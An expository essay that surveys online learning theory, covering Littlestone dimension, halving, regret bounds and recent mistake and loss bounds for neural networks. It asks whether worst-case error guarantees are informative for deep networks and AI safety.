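# Are worst-case learning-theoretic error bounds meaningful for deep neural networks?

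## What a worst-case error bound promises

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies how well a program can learn a rule from examples. Many of its results are bounds, which are proven limits on how often the program will be wrong. The strictest are worst-case bounds, which hold for every possible sequence of data, including one that an opponent designs to make the program fail.

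Deep neural networks also learn from examples. They are layered functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and most current AI systems use them. Some people who work on AI safety would like worst-case error bounds for such systems, especially those that keep learning after release. Researchers disagree about whether the existing bounds are useful for this purpose. The theory was first developed for much simpler learners, and Gourdeau (2023) notes in passing, in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, that the standard theory has failed to explain why networks with far more weights than they seem to need work so well.

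### The online game

Most worst-case bounds belong to online learning, a game played in rounds. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, set out the version that later work builds on. In each round the learner receives an input, say a list of yes/no attributes of an email, and predicts a label, 0 or 1. It then finds out whether the prediction was right and may revise its method before the next round. There is no separate training phase, so every prediction counts.

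The hypothesis class is the set of prediction rules the learner may choose from. For a neural network of fixed shape, the class is every function that some setting of the weights produces. A mistake bound caps the total number of wrong predictions the learner makes on any allowed sequence, however long.

In an adversarial sequence, an opponent who has seen all the learner's past predictions chooses the inputs and labels one at a time. Chase and Freitag (2018), in *Model Theory and Machine Learning*, stress that this setting has no probability distribution, so nothing restricts how the next input is generated. The opponent is only a mathematical device. An error bound that holds for data chosen by such an opponent also holds when the data are affected by seasonal change, unusual users or bad luck.

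An opponent with complete freedom could declare every prediction wrong, so the opponent must be restricted in some way. The usual restriction is realizability, the assumption that some rule in the class fits every label. Gourdeau points out that the opponent need not choose that rule beforehand, as long as at least one rule still agrees with all the labels so far after each round. Without realizability, the learner is in the agnostic setting, where no finite cap on mistakes exists and only a weaker kind of guarantee is possible.

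### Halving, and why the size of the class misleads

Suppose there are 1,024 candidate rules and one of them is perfect. The halving algorithm keeps a list of the rules that have made no error so far, and it predicts whatever the majority of them predict. It errs at most 10 times, even over a million predictions. Each time it errs, at least half the rules on the list were wrong, and it removes them. The perfect rule always stays on the list, and a list of 1,024 rules can halve only 10 times before one rule is left.

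For a class of any finite size, the same argument limits the mistakes to at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules. This bound can be far too high. Littlestone gives the example of rules that each label exactly one input 1 and all others 0. With 30 yes/no attributes, there are over a billion such rules, so the bound is 30 mistakes. But the halving algorithm makes at most one, because its first mistake reveals the target rule. He also constructs a class of nine rules on eight inputs for which an opponent can force the halving algorithm to make three mistakes, while a better learner makes at most two.

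Halving can also be slow, because it evaluates every surviving rule in every round, so its running time grows with the size of the class. For some narrow classes, a fast learner does nearly as well as any learner could. Littlestone's Winnow algorithm keeps one weight per attribute and predicts 1 when the weights of the attributes present add up to more than a threshold. After a mistake, it either doubles the weights of the attributes present or sets them to zero. If the true rule is "1 whenever any of these *k* attributes is present", out of *n* attributes, Winnow makes at most 2*k* log₂ *n* + 2 mistakes. With 3 relevant attributes, that is 62 mistakes among 1,024 attributes and 122 among roughly a million. These bounds are informative, and Winnow takes only a few lines of code, but the class can express very little.

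### VC dimension, Littlestone dimension and the 1988 theorem

Two measures improve on counting the rules in a class. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For instance, a class has VC dimension 3 if its rules can produce all eight labelings of some set of three inputs, but cannot produce all sixteen labelings of any set of four.

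The Littlestone dimension allows each input to depend on the labels before it. These choices form a tree with an input at each branching point, where label 0 leads left and label 1 leads right. The next input can differ between the two sides. A complete tree of depth *d* has 2^*d* routes from top to bottom. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which, for every route, some rule in the class gives exactly the labels along it.

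The Littlestone dimension is at least the VC dimension, because any set of inputs that the class can label in every way yields a tree with those inputs in the same order on every route. It is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules in the class, because each route requires a different rule.

Littlestone's theorem is that, under realizability, the best mistake bound any deterministic learner can have equals this dimension exactly.

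One half of the proof is a strategy for the opponent. The opponent takes the deepest tree and presents the input at the top. Whatever label the learner predicts, the opponent announces the other one, moves down the branch for that announced label and presents the input there. After *d* rounds the learner has made *d* mistakes. The opponent is allowed to announce these labels because some rule in the class fits all of them.

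The other half is a learner, the Standard Optimal Algorithm. Like the halving algorithm, it keeps the list of rules that fit the past. When a new input arrives, it splits the list into the rules that label this input 0 and those that label it 1. It predicts the label whose part has the larger Littlestone dimension, whereas halving would choose the part with more rules. Say the list has dimension *d*. The two parts cannot both have dimension *d*, because joining their two trees beneath the new input would then give a tree of depth *d* + 1. So each wrong prediction leaves a list of dimension at most *d* − 1, and at dimension zero only the correct rule remains.

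An exact answer like this is rare. In *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) observe that other dimensions in learning theory typically measure only roughly how hard a class is to learn. They add that the exact answer holds only for deterministic learners on realizable data.

### Thresholds: one dimension is 1, the other infinite

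Threshold rules are the standard example of how far the two dimensions can differ. Let the inputs be numbers between 0 and 1, and let each rule have a threshold *a*, giving label 1 to every input of at least *a* and label 0 to the rest. A clinic that flags every temperature above some cutoff uses a rule of this kind.

The VC dimension of threshold classifiers is 1. A threshold can give any single input either label, but no threshold can label the smaller of two inputs 1 and the larger 0.

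The Littlestone dimension is infinite, so one of the easiest learning problems has no finite mistake bound. The opponent first presents 0.5. If the learner predicts 1, the opponent answers 0, which puts the threshold above 0.5, and presents 0.75 next. If the learner then predicts 0, the opponent answers 1, so the threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.75, and the next input is 0.625. An interval of possible thresholds always remains, and the opponent can always split it again. The learner is wrong in every round, however long the game lasts, even though some threshold always fits all the answers so far.

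But computers have limited precision. With 16 bits per threshold there are 65,536 possible thresholds, so after 16 cuts the opponent has only one left. Littlestone showed that 2^*n* thresholds have VC dimension 1 and an optimal mistake bound of exactly *n*. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, state the bound for any number *c* of thresholds as log₂ *c*, rounded down. The infinite bound therefore falls to 16. This is an improvement, but 32-bit thresholds would double the bound, even though finding a sensible cutoff is no harder with 32 bits than with 16.

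The same thing happens with halfspaces, which are closer to neural networks. A halfspace draws a flat boundary through the space of inputs and labels each input by the side it falls on, as a single on/off artificial neuron does. Bun, Livni and Moran (2021), in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, list halfspaces among the classes with bounded VC dimension but unbounded Littlestone dimension. A finite mistake bound for networks therefore needs some further assumption.

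### When no rule is perfect

Real labels contain errors, and a class seldom contains a perfect rule. In the agnostic setting, the theory therefore measures regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a comparator on the same sequence. Here the loss is the number of mistakes, and the comparator is the best fixed rule in the class, chosen with hindsight.

Even this fails if the opponent may set the label after it sees the prediction. The information theorist Thomas Cover noticed in 1965 that two rules, such as "always 0" and "always 1", are enough to show this. The opponent contradicts every prediction, so the learner is wrong in all *T* rounds, while one of the two constant rules is right in at least half of them. The regret is therefore at least *T*/2, or half a mistake per round, however long the game runs. The standard remedy is to make the opponent fix each label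 before the prediction and let the learner randomise so that the opponent cannot guess the prediction.

The Littlestone dimension, *L*, also governs regret under those terms. In *Agnostic Online Learning*, Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz constructed a learner whose expected regret after *T* rounds is at most √(½ · *L* · *T* · ln *T*), and proved that every learner has expected regret of at least √(*L* · *T* / 8) on some sequence. Their learner combines "experts", which are modified copies of the Standard Optimal Algorithm. There is one expert for every choice of at most *L* rounds, and it treats the algorithm's predictions in exactly those rounds as mistakes and flips them. The algorithm errs at most *L* times on data labelled by any given rule, so one of the experts predicts that rule's labels perfectly. There are at most about *T*^*L* experts. In each round the learner picks an expert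 at random, with probability proportional to the expert's weight, and uses its prediction. It then reduces the weight of every expert that was wrong. The learner's regret bound depends on the number of experts only through its logarithm. According to Filmus and colleagues, later work removed the factor ln *T*, which leaves regret of the order of √(*L* · *T*) + *L*.

So regret grows with the square root of the product of the dimension and the number of rounds, and regret per round shrinks towards zero. There are only 65,536 16-bit thresholds, so each can serve as its own expert. Over 10,000 rounds, the upper bound is then about 236 more mistakes than the best threshold makes, and the lower bound is about 141. The upper bound is equivalent to an error rate 2.4 percentage points above that of the best threshold. After a million rounds, the difference falls to about a quarter of a point.

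That is a good guarantee if some threshold has a low error rate. If the best threshold is wrong 40% of the time, the learner may be wrong 42% of the time and still satisfy the bound.

### The other kind of bound

Most of the theory that people try to apply to trained networks assumes independent samples. The learner gets a batch of examples, each drawn separately from one fixed distribution, and chooses a rule. A generalization bound then caps how often that rule errs on new draws from the same distribution. The bound holds only with high probability, since the batch might be unrepresentative. The VC dimension governs these bounds.

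Thresholds show how much the change of setting matters. With unlimited precision, they have no finite mistake bound in the online game. By a formula that Chase and Freitag quote, however, a class of VC dimension *d* needs at most the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8*d*/ε) log₂(13/ε) examples to reach an error rate of ε with probability 1 − δ. For the same thresholds, that is at most 1,284 examples for an error rate of 5% with 99% confidence.

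The reason lies in where the inputs fall. After some rounds the learner knows a largest input with label 0 and a smallest input with label 1, and it can only go wrong in the gap between them. The opponent aims at the gap every time. A random draw rarely lands there: in round *t* it does so only if it is one of the two draws nearest the threshold so far, which has a chance of at most 2/*t*. Over the first 1,000 rounds that adds up to fewer than 15 mistakes on average, where the opponent would have forced 1,000. (Intermediate cases exist, such as a smoothed adversary, who has to choose a spread-out distribution for each input instead of the exact input.)

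For agnostic learning, the online and statistical bounds have nearly the same form. Ben-David and colleagues note that regret per round scales like √(*L*/*T*), up to logarithmic factors, and the excess error on *T* independent samples like √(VC/*T*). The online guarantee is stronger, though. Standard conversions turn any learner with a mistake bound into one that works on independent samples, but the reverse can be impossible, as it is for thresholds. A mistake bound also assumes no data distribution, so unlike a generalization bound, it still holds when the data drift. This is much of its appeal for systems that keep learning in a changing world.

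### Four questions for any bound

A correct theorem can still be useless to someone working with an actual network. Whether it is useful depends on the answers to four questions.

The bound assumes realizability, which for a network means that some setting of the weights gets every label right for the whole life of the system. Ben-David and colleagues suspect that Littlestone's theory got little attention from online learning researchers partly because this assumption is so strong. The bound also assumes that the correct label is revealed after every prediction, but many deployed systems never receive that feedback. The bound applies to the Standard Optimal Algorithm, which nobody uses to train networks. That algorithm would have to compute the Littlestone dimension in every round, and Daga and Ramu note in their review of earlier work that this is hard in general.

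A bound is vacuous if it is true but no better than what one knows without it. A bound of 100% on the error rate is vacuous, and with two labels a bound of 50% is hardly better, since, as Filmus and colleagues remark, random guessing achieves that. It is easy to get a vacuous bound for a neural network. A network with one million weights of 16 bits each, small by present standards, has up to 2^16,000,000 settings, so the halving argument caps its mistakes at 16 million, far more than the 60,000 mistakes possible on a sequence of 60,000 labels. Assuming independent samples does not solve the problem. The simplest bound for finite classes, which Gourdeau states, requires (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) examples, where |*H*| is the number of rules. With 60,000 examples, the resulting bound on the error rate ε is about 18,500%. Both calculations rely on the network's size alone and count every setting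 of the weights as if it mattered. A finer measure might give a much smaller bound.

A learner with a smaller worst-case error bound can make more mistakes on average. Daga and Ramu showed this for rules that give label 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it. The natural learner waits for an input with label 1 and then searches for the two ends of the interval. For about half of all domain sizes below 100,000, an opponent can force it to make one more mistake than the best possible learner. They also built a learner that is optimal in the worst case, but on random streams it makes more mistakes on average than the natural one.

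A mistake bound may not limit what matters for safety, because it counts all mistakes equally and does not determine when they happen. Littlestone warned that the opponent can repeat one harmless input for as long as it likes before presenting one that the learner cannot handle. A learner with a bound of 10 may go a million rounds without an error and then make its tenth mistake. This hardly matters in a spam filter. But if one of the ten mistakes can do damage that no later good behaviour makes up for, the bound does not establish that the system is safe.

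## Theorems on neural networks facing an adversarial sequence

The smallest neural network has one input neuron and one output neuron. The output neuron multiplies the input by a weight, adds a constant, and gives one label if the result is at least zero and the other if it is negative. This is a threshold rule, so an opponent can make the learner err in every round. Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel (2025) point out in *Online Learning of Neural Networks* that even this network has no finite mistake bound without a further assumption. Larger networks can compute the same functions, so the same is true of them.

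These theorems usually assume a margin, a minimum distance γ between the inputs and a neuron's decision boundary. Suppose the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the threshold must stay at least γ = 0.1 away from all of them. The interval of possible thresholds starts with length 2 and halves with each forced mistake. After three mistakes its length is 0.25, and the opponent cannot halve it again without putting an input within 0.1 of the threshold.

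A single output neuron is still easy to learn when it has more than one input neuron, but hidden layers make learning much harder. The perceptron, a learning algorithm from 1958, adds the input to its weights or subtracts it from them after each mistake. If the inputs have length at most 1 and some flat boundary separates the two labels with margin γ, it makes at most 1/γ² mistakes. For γ = 0.1, that is at most 100 mistakes, regardless of the number of input neurons.

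### When the learner sees exact outputs

More informative feedback can replace the margin for some networks. In *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps*, Geneson, Li and Tang (2025) studied networks with real-valued outputs and let the learner see the network's exact output after each prediction. They also limited how many arithmetic operations the learner may perform per round, motivated by a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, that required cloud companies to report customers who used more than 10^26 operations in a single run.

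A one-layer network takes a weighted sum of its *n* inputs, adds a bias and passes the result through an activation function. If the activation function is invertible, as the sigmoid is, the learner can undo it and obtain a linear equation for the *n* weights and the bias. Each mistake gives an equation that does not follow from the earlier ones, and *n* + 1 such equations determine the network. Geneson and colleagues prove that *n* + 1 is the best possible mistake bound. The same bound holds for the ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For the invertible activations they consider, the learner can still guarantee a finite number of mistakes when the number of operations it may perform per round is limited to a multiple of *n*.

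With two layers the guarantee disappears, even if the learner has unlimited computation. Four hidden ReLU neurons with a single input can produce an almost rectangular bump that equals 1 between 0 and some point *c* and 0 a little further out. The opponent searches for *c* by halving, as with a threshold, and the learner's prediction is off by at least 1/2 in every round. The sides of the bump must get steeper as the inputs move closer together, which requires ever larger weights. This proof therefore leaves open whether limiting the weights would help.

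### A margin in the first layer

Daniely and colleagues consider classification by networks of any depth and width. The inputs are points of length at most 1 in *d* dimensions, and the labels come from a finite set. Every neuron outputs the sign of its weighted sum, +1 or −1. They assume that some network of this kind labels the whole sequence correctly. Sign activations are unusual in practice, except in "binarized" networks for low-power devices. But if no input falls within the margin, any function that agrees with the sign function outside the margin can replace it, so the results extend to some smoother activations.

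The main theorem assumes a margin only in the first hidden layer. This margin, γ, is the smallest distance between any input in the sequence and the boundary of any first-layer neuron. These flat boundaries divide the input space into regions. All inputs in one region produce the same first-layer outputs and therefore get the same label, so the later layers only assign labels to regions.

The number of regions that contain inputs is at most the totally-separable packing number TS(*d*, γ), a quantity from geometry. It is the largest number of points in the unit ball such that any two of them lie on opposite sides of some flat boundary that stays at least γ away from every point. The points can be pictured as the centers of balls of radius γ, with flat sheets between the balls that don't cut into any of them. The bound holds because picking one input from each occupied region gives such a packing.

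Daniely and colleagues construct a learner that makes at most TS(*d*, γ)/γ² mistakes, up to constant and logarithmic factors. This bound does not depend on the number of possible labels. They also show that for every learner, some network and sequence force it to make on the order of TS(*d*, γ) + 1/γ² mistakes.

The learner is given only the final label, so a mistake doesn't reveal which hidden neuron was wrong. The proof deals with this in stages, first showing that few hidden neurons matter. It considers the smallest group of first-layer neurons whose outputs still determine every label in the sequence. For each neuron in the group, there must be two occupied regions that have different labels and differ only in that neuron's output, because otherwise the neuron could be removed from the group. The proof links these two regions. Each link changes a different neuron's output, so the links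 cannot form a loop, since going around it would change each of those outputs once and never change it back. Without loops, *g* links connect at least *g* + 1 regions. There are at most TS(*d*, γ) occupied regions, so the group has fewer than TS(*d*, γ) neurons.

A perceptron could learn each neuron in the group with at most 1/γ² corrections if the rounds that call for them were known. Because they are not, the learner runs one expert for each possible schedule, meaning each way of assigning correction rounds to the *g* perceptrons. It predicts by a weighted vote and halves an expert's weight whenever that expert contributes to a mistake. The expert with the right schedule puts inputs in the wrong region at most *g*/γ² times, and makes one more mistake per region in learning the region's label.

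The vote makes at most three times as many mistakes as the best expert, plus three times the logarithm of the number of experts. The number of experts is enormous, but its logarithm is only about *g*/γ² times another logarithm. Because the learner changes nothing after a correct prediction, rounds without mistakes add no schedules, so the bound does not grow with the length of the game.

### Exponentially many mistakes

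The lower bound is easier to prove. The opponent takes a packing of the largest possible size, presents its points one by one and contradicts every prediction. Some network always fits the resulting labels. Its first layer contains the boundaries that separate the points, its second layer contains one neuron for each region with label 1, and its output neuron outputs 1 if any of those neurons is active. The margin assumption concerns only the first layer, so it holds whatever labels the opponent announces.

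For example, suppose each input has 100 yes/no attributes, coded as +0.1 or −0.1, so that every input has length 1. A first layer with 100 neurons, one for each attribute, separates all 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations with a margin of 0.1. The label can be any function of the attributes, so the opponent can force a mistake on every combination. Even if coin flips chose the labels instead, any learner would get about half of them wrong on average.

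Daniely and colleagues use a grid to derive general bounds on the packing number. It is at least (2⌊1/(2γ√*d*)⌋)^*d*, where the brackets mean rounding down, and at most (1.5/γ)^*d*. The lower bound grows exponentially with *d* when γ is at most 1/(2√*d*). For any margin up to 1/2, the packing number is at least *d*, so no bound of this kind can be independent of the input dimension.

However, the exponential bound relies on networks too large for anyone to build. By the halving argument, a network whose weights occupy *N* bits has a mistake bound of about *N*, so an opponent needs a network with roughly 10^30 bits of weights to force 10^30 mistakes. The theorem allows this because it does not limit width, and a first-layer margin alone does not limit it either. The lower bound therefore shows that such a margin cannot give a good guarantee by itself, but it does not imply that an opponent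 could force anything like 10^30 mistakes with networks of realistic size.

### Labels that depend on few directions

Daniely and colleagues remove the dependence on *d* in two ways. One is to assume a multi-index model, in which the label depends only on the input's position along *k* perpendicular directions, which the learner does not know, with *k* much smaller than *d*. Some researchers conjecture that many natural tasks have this kind of hidden structure, which would help explain why networks learn from less data than the number of inputs suggests.

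In this model, the packing number for *k* dimensions replaces the one for *d*. The proof again uses the smallest group of neurons that determines every label. Each of these neurons separates two neighbouring regions with different labels. If its boundary tilted towards an irrelevant direction, a small step in that direction alone could cross the boundary and change the label, which the model rules out. So the boundaries depend only on the *k* relevant directions, and the occupied regions still give a packing with margin γ after all other coordinates are deleted.

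The resulting bound is about (1.5/γ)^(*k*+2), which is about 170 million mistakes for γ = 0.1 and *k* = 5. A language model that trains on 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each of them once cannot make more than 10^13 mistakes, so a bound above that is vacuous. For this model, a bound of 170 million would be excellent, because it would limit the error rate to less than 0.002%.

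But this figure leaves out the constants and logarithms in the proof. With them, the bound is about 32 billion, which is still informative. The number of directions, *k*, matters more. At *k* = 10, the bound is 130 trillion even without the constants and logarithms, and it seems unlikely that the next word of a text depends on only ten directions of the preceding text.

The learner also has to know the margin in advance. Daniely and colleagues give a version that does not require this, but its guarantee is on the order of the fourth power of the original bound. The fourth power of 170 million is about 10^33. They do not know whether a better method exists.

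### A margin at every neuron

The other remedy assumes a margin γ at every neuron in every layer. For a hidden or output neuron, the inputs are the signs computed by the layer below, scaled to form a vector of length 1. If the neuron gives them all equal weight, it takes a majority vote, and a margin of 0.1 means the vote is never closer than 55 to 45.

A clear majority is easy to detect from a sample, as in an opinion poll. For a network with one hidden layer, Daniely and colleagues draw hidden neurons at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights in the final vote. About 1/γ² of them are enough to find the correct majority for a given input. The same sample has to work for every input in the sequence, which raises the number needed by another factor of 1/γ². The proof treats each input as a rule that labels the neurons +1 or −1. The perceptron's mistake bound limits the VC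 dimension of these rules to 1/γ², so by a classic theorem, some sample of about 1/γ⁴ neurons gives the correct majority for all inputs at once.

In a deeper network, each sampled neuron is the result of a vote in the layer below, again with margin γ, so the proof repeats the sampling layer by layer down to the first. With *L* hidden layers, this gives about 1/γ^(4*L*) first-layer neurons, and the learner needs up to 1/γ² corrections for each. The mistake bound is 1/γ^(4*L*+2) times the logarithm of the number of labels, up to constants and further logarithms. It doesn't depend on the input dimension or the width.

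The bound depends very strongly on depth. For γ = 0.1, it is 10^6 mistakes with one hidden layer, 10^10 with two and 10^14 with three, which is already more than the 10^13 tokens. At depth 10 it is 10^42. To bring it down to 10^13 at that depth, every neuron would need a margin of about 0.49 on every input. With equal weights, that means votes of roughly 75 to 25 or better.

Such a large number may be needed only for the proof. Daniely and colleagues mention a lower bound for this setting of the smaller of 1/γ² and *d*, up to a constant. With a margin of 0.1 and at least 100 inputs, that is about 100 mistakes. The true number for ten layers is somewhere between 100 and 10^42, and they leave open whether the exponential dependence on depth is necessary.

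Earlier work had the same difficulty. In 2015 Alexander Rakhlin, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari published regret bounds for networks with Lipschitz activations, whose output changes by at most *C* times the change in their input. They assumed a convex loss but did not need realizability. As Daniely and colleagues restate it, the regret after *T* rounds is at most of the order of √(*T* log *d*) · (*BC*)^O(*L*), where *L* is the depth and *B* limits the sum of the absolute weights entering a neuron. If *BC* and *L* are both 10 and the exponent is exactly *L*, the second factor is 10^10. Even ignoring the log *d* factor, the bound on regret per round drops below 1 only after 10^20 rounds. The newer result does not depend on *B* and comes with an explicit algorithm, whereas the older one shows only that a suitable learner exists.

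### Squared loss instead of mistakes

So far every mistake has counted the same. In regression, the learner predicts a number, and its loss depends on how far off that number is. *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) shows that measuring errors this way can make an infinite bound finite without requiring a margin. The paper studies networks with one hidden layer of *k* ReLU neurons. Each hidden neuron's incoming weights form a vector of length at most 1, and the output weights and the network's output all lie between −1 and 1. It assumes that some network of this kind fits the whole sequence exactly.

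Classification here means that any deviation from the correct number counts as a full mistake. Under this rule, no learner has a finite mistake bound, even for networks with one input, two hidden neurons, and limited weights and biases. This strengthens the two-layer result of Geneson and colleagues, which required four hidden neurons and unlimited weights.

Limiting the weights rules out the steep bump, but the opponent can use a very low step instead. The difference of two ReLU neurons can be 0 up to some point, rise with slope 1 to a height *h*, and stay there. If *h* is 2^−20, a little under one millionth, the rise is also 2^−20 wide, and the opponent can halve the interval of possible positions 20 times before it is too narrow to contain the rise. A lower step allows more halvings, so the opponent can force any number of mistakes. With *h* = 2^−20, however, a learner that always predicts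 0 is never off by more than a millionth, and its total squared loss over the 20 rounds is less than 2 × 10^−11.

For these networks, Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that some learner has total squared loss at most on the order of *k*² log⁴ *d*, however long the sequence. When the input dimension *d* is much larger than *k*², an adversary can force any learner to lose at least on the order of *k*² log(*d*/*k*²), so the factor *k*² is unavoidable in that case.

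A total loss of at most *S* also limits the number of large errors, since at most *S*/ε² predictions can be off by more than ε. With 100 hidden neurons, the factor *k*² is 10,000, which alone would allow a million errors larger than 0.1. The bound also includes the factor log⁴ *d*, which is over 2,000 for 1,000 inputs even with natural logarithms, and an unspecified constant.

The upper bound comes from a general method that refines halving. The class contains infinitely many functions, so counting them is useless, but a finite number of representatives may approximate all of them to within an accuracy ε. The number needed, *N*(ε), grows as ε shrinks. Doron-Arad and colleagues integrate the logarithm of *N*(ε) over all levels of accuracy and call the result the entropy potential.

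Suppose the opponent can still choose between two labels for an input, and the loss between the two is γ (here a gap between labels, unrelated to the margin). At accuracies much finer than γ, no representative can be close both to a function that gives one label and to a function that gives the other. The two groups of functions therefore need separate representatives, and for at least one of the labels, half as many as before are enough. At coarser accuracies nothing need change. So the potential can fall by an amount proportional to γ, and since it starts at a finite value and never goes below zero, the gaps cannot add up to more than a fixed total. A big gap removes a lot of the potential and a tiny gap removes very little, whereas ordinary halving has to charge one full mistake for either. (To obtain the slow growth with *d* for ReLU networks, the proof handles large gaps with a separate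 argument.)

The method also gives a bound in terms of the number *p* of adjustable weights. If *N*(ε) is at most (*A*/ε)^*p* for some constant *A*, and the loss in a single round is at most 1, the total squared loss is at most about 8*p*(log₂ *A* + 1.44). For a million weights and *A* = 1,000, that is about 91 million. Unlike the halving bound, this bound does not depend on how many bits store each weight. It can be far below the number of observations in a long training run if the network has many fewer weights than there are observations and some setting of the weights fits every observation exactly.

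Even with squared loss, the total loss can grow without limit if the class is too rich. Doron-Arad and colleagues also consider all functions on a *d*-dimensional cube whose slope stays below some limit, with the error raised to the power *q* as the loss. The total is finite exactly when *q* is larger than *d*, so for squared loss, where *q* = 2, it is finite only with one input. With two inputs the total grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds *T*, and with 100 inputs it grows at least like *T*^0.98, which is almost as fast as *T*. The prediction errors still shrink to zero eventually, but that can take very long. With 100 inputs and a slope limit of 1, their bound on the number of errors above 0.1 is 80^100, or about 10^190.

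Depth raises the bound for ReLU networks as well. For width *k* and depth *L*, the total squared loss is at most on the order of *k*^*L*, up to logarithmic factors. With width 1,000 and depth 10, *k*^*L* is 10^30. The matching lower bound applies only if the number of inputs exceeds *k*^*L*, and no real network of that shape has 10^30 inputs. The bound based on the number of weights is much tighter for such a network. With ten million weights and *A* as large as 10^30, the formula above gives about 8 billion.

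### What a fast learner can achieve

These are bounds on what a learner can achieve with unlimited computing time. For a single ReLU neuron without a bias, Doron-Arad and colleagues give a fast algorithm whose total squared loss stays below a constant that does not depend on the input dimension. For two or more neurons, they prove a hardness result that assumes the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproven but widely used conjecture that certain logical puzzles take exponential time to solve even approximately.

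If the conjecture is true, no proper learner whose running time is polynomial in *d* can keep its total loss substantially below *d*, even for two hidden neurons. A proper learner always predicts with a network from the class itself. The slow learner's total loss in the same case grows only like a power of log *d*. It is an open question whether a fast learner could achieve a much lower loss by using other functions, such as a much wider network. This matters because practitioners often train networks larger than the task seems to require.

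Daniely and colleagues' learner is much further from practical use. It runs more than *g*^*g* experts, where *g* is its limit on the number of important neurons. In the example with five directions and a margin of 0.1, *g* could be as large as 759,375, and the number of experts would then have about 4.5 million digits. Daniely and colleagues list finding an efficient algorithm with a good mistake bound as an open problem.

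In practice, people train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts one network's weights in small steps. None of the upper bounds for deep networks applies to SGD, because they were proved for other learners and a bound on one learner's mistakes doesn't limit another's. The lower bounds do apply, because they hold for every deterministic learner and SGD is deterministic once its random seed is fixed. The theory can therefore show that some sequences are hard for SGD, but it can't guarantee that SGD performs well on any sequence.

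The margin is a further obstacle because the people who run a network rarely know it. The theorems define it over the entire sequence, including inputs that have not yet arrived, and a single input close to a single boundary can make it tiny. Roughly, if a neuron's weighted sums are spread smoothly around zero, the closest of *T* inputs is typically about 1/*T* from its boundary. The factor 1/γ² is then about *T*², far more than the *T* mistakes that are possible. Such a bound can be informative only if something keeps the inputs away from the boundaries, or if another network fits the same labels with a wider margin. The theorems allow the second possibility, since they accept any network that fits the sequence, but they provide no way to find one.

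## What happens when realizability or the adversary is relaxed

The mistake bounds for networks assume that some network in the class fits every label. Enlarging the class makes this more likely but also raises the bound. For example, the class of all rules on 100 yes/no attributes is sure to contain the true rule, but its mistake bound is 2^100. Restricting the class to 4,096 simple rules lowers the bound to 12 but probably excludes the true rule.

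Text violates realizability even when the class contains every rule that gives one fixed prediction per context. Every document starts from the same empty context, but different documents start with different words, so no such rule can predict them all. A bound for such data has to weaken the realizability assumption, and keeping the bound small may require stronger assumptions about the adversary.

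### Two meanings of realizability

In the online game, realizability means that the class contains a perfect rule. For a Bayesian learner, which gives each rule a prior probability before seeing any data, it means that the true rule's prior probability is above zero.

The halving argument also works when rules have unequal prior probabilities, and the class may then be infinite. Suppose the learner predicts by a vote weighted by the rules' prior probabilities, and drops every rule that the data contradict. Each mistake then removes at least half of the remaining probability. The true rule, with prior probability *w*, is never dropped, so the learner makes at most log₂(1/*w*) mistakes. If *N* rules have equal priors, this is the ordinary halving bound. If a rule's prior instead halves with each extra bit in the program that computes it, and the true rule has a 10,000-bit program, the learner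 makes at most 10,000 mistakes, however many longer programs the class contains.

Rules may also give probabilities instead of fixed answers, which suits text better. The usual penalty is then the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A Bayesian learner averages the forecasts of all its rules, so it gives the whole sequence at least *w* times the probability that any single rule with prior *w* gives it. Its total log loss, in bits, therefore exceeds that rule's by at most log₂(1/*w*) on every sequence. This bound holds even if no rule is true. Realizability matters only for concluding that the forecasts are good, since the learner can stay close to a bad rule.

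Using only Bayesian predictors loses little in principle. According to *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, some Bayesian predictor matches any given predictor up to a term that grows logarithmically with the number of observations. If the truth is in the class, a statistician therefore needs only the right prior. But nobody knows what that prior is for a neural network, and log₂(1/*w*) is small only if the prior already favours the truth.

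### Turning a mistake bound into a regret bound

The agnostic approach does not assume that any rule is perfect. Its main tool is Hedge, which Ben-David and colleagues also used. Hedge makes a weighted random choice among *N* experts, which can be any sources of predictions. The experts start with equal weights, and after each round Hedge multiplies the weight of every wrong expert by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number.

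If the wrong experts hold a share *p* of the weight in a round, Hedge errs with probability *p*, and the logarithm of the total weight falls by at least η*p* − η²/8. If the best expert makes *m* mistakes, its final weight is e^(−η*m*)/*N*, and the total weight is at least that large. The expected regret over *T* rounds is therefore at most (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8. The best choice of η makes this √((*T*/2) ln *N*).

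Each of Ben-David and colleagues' experts ran a copy of the Standard Optimal Algorithm and flipped its predictions in its own list of rounds. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2026) describes the general construction, which works for any deterministic learner with a mistake bound *M* and uses lists of at most *M* rounds. Each expert trains its copy of the learner on the expert's own predictions, including the flipped ones, instead of the true labels, so noise in the data never reaches the copy.

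As before, one expert reproduces the best rule's labels exactly. There are at most (e*T*/*M*)^*M* lists, so Hedge's regret is at most √(*TM* ln(e*T*/*M*)). *Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2024) states the bound in this form.

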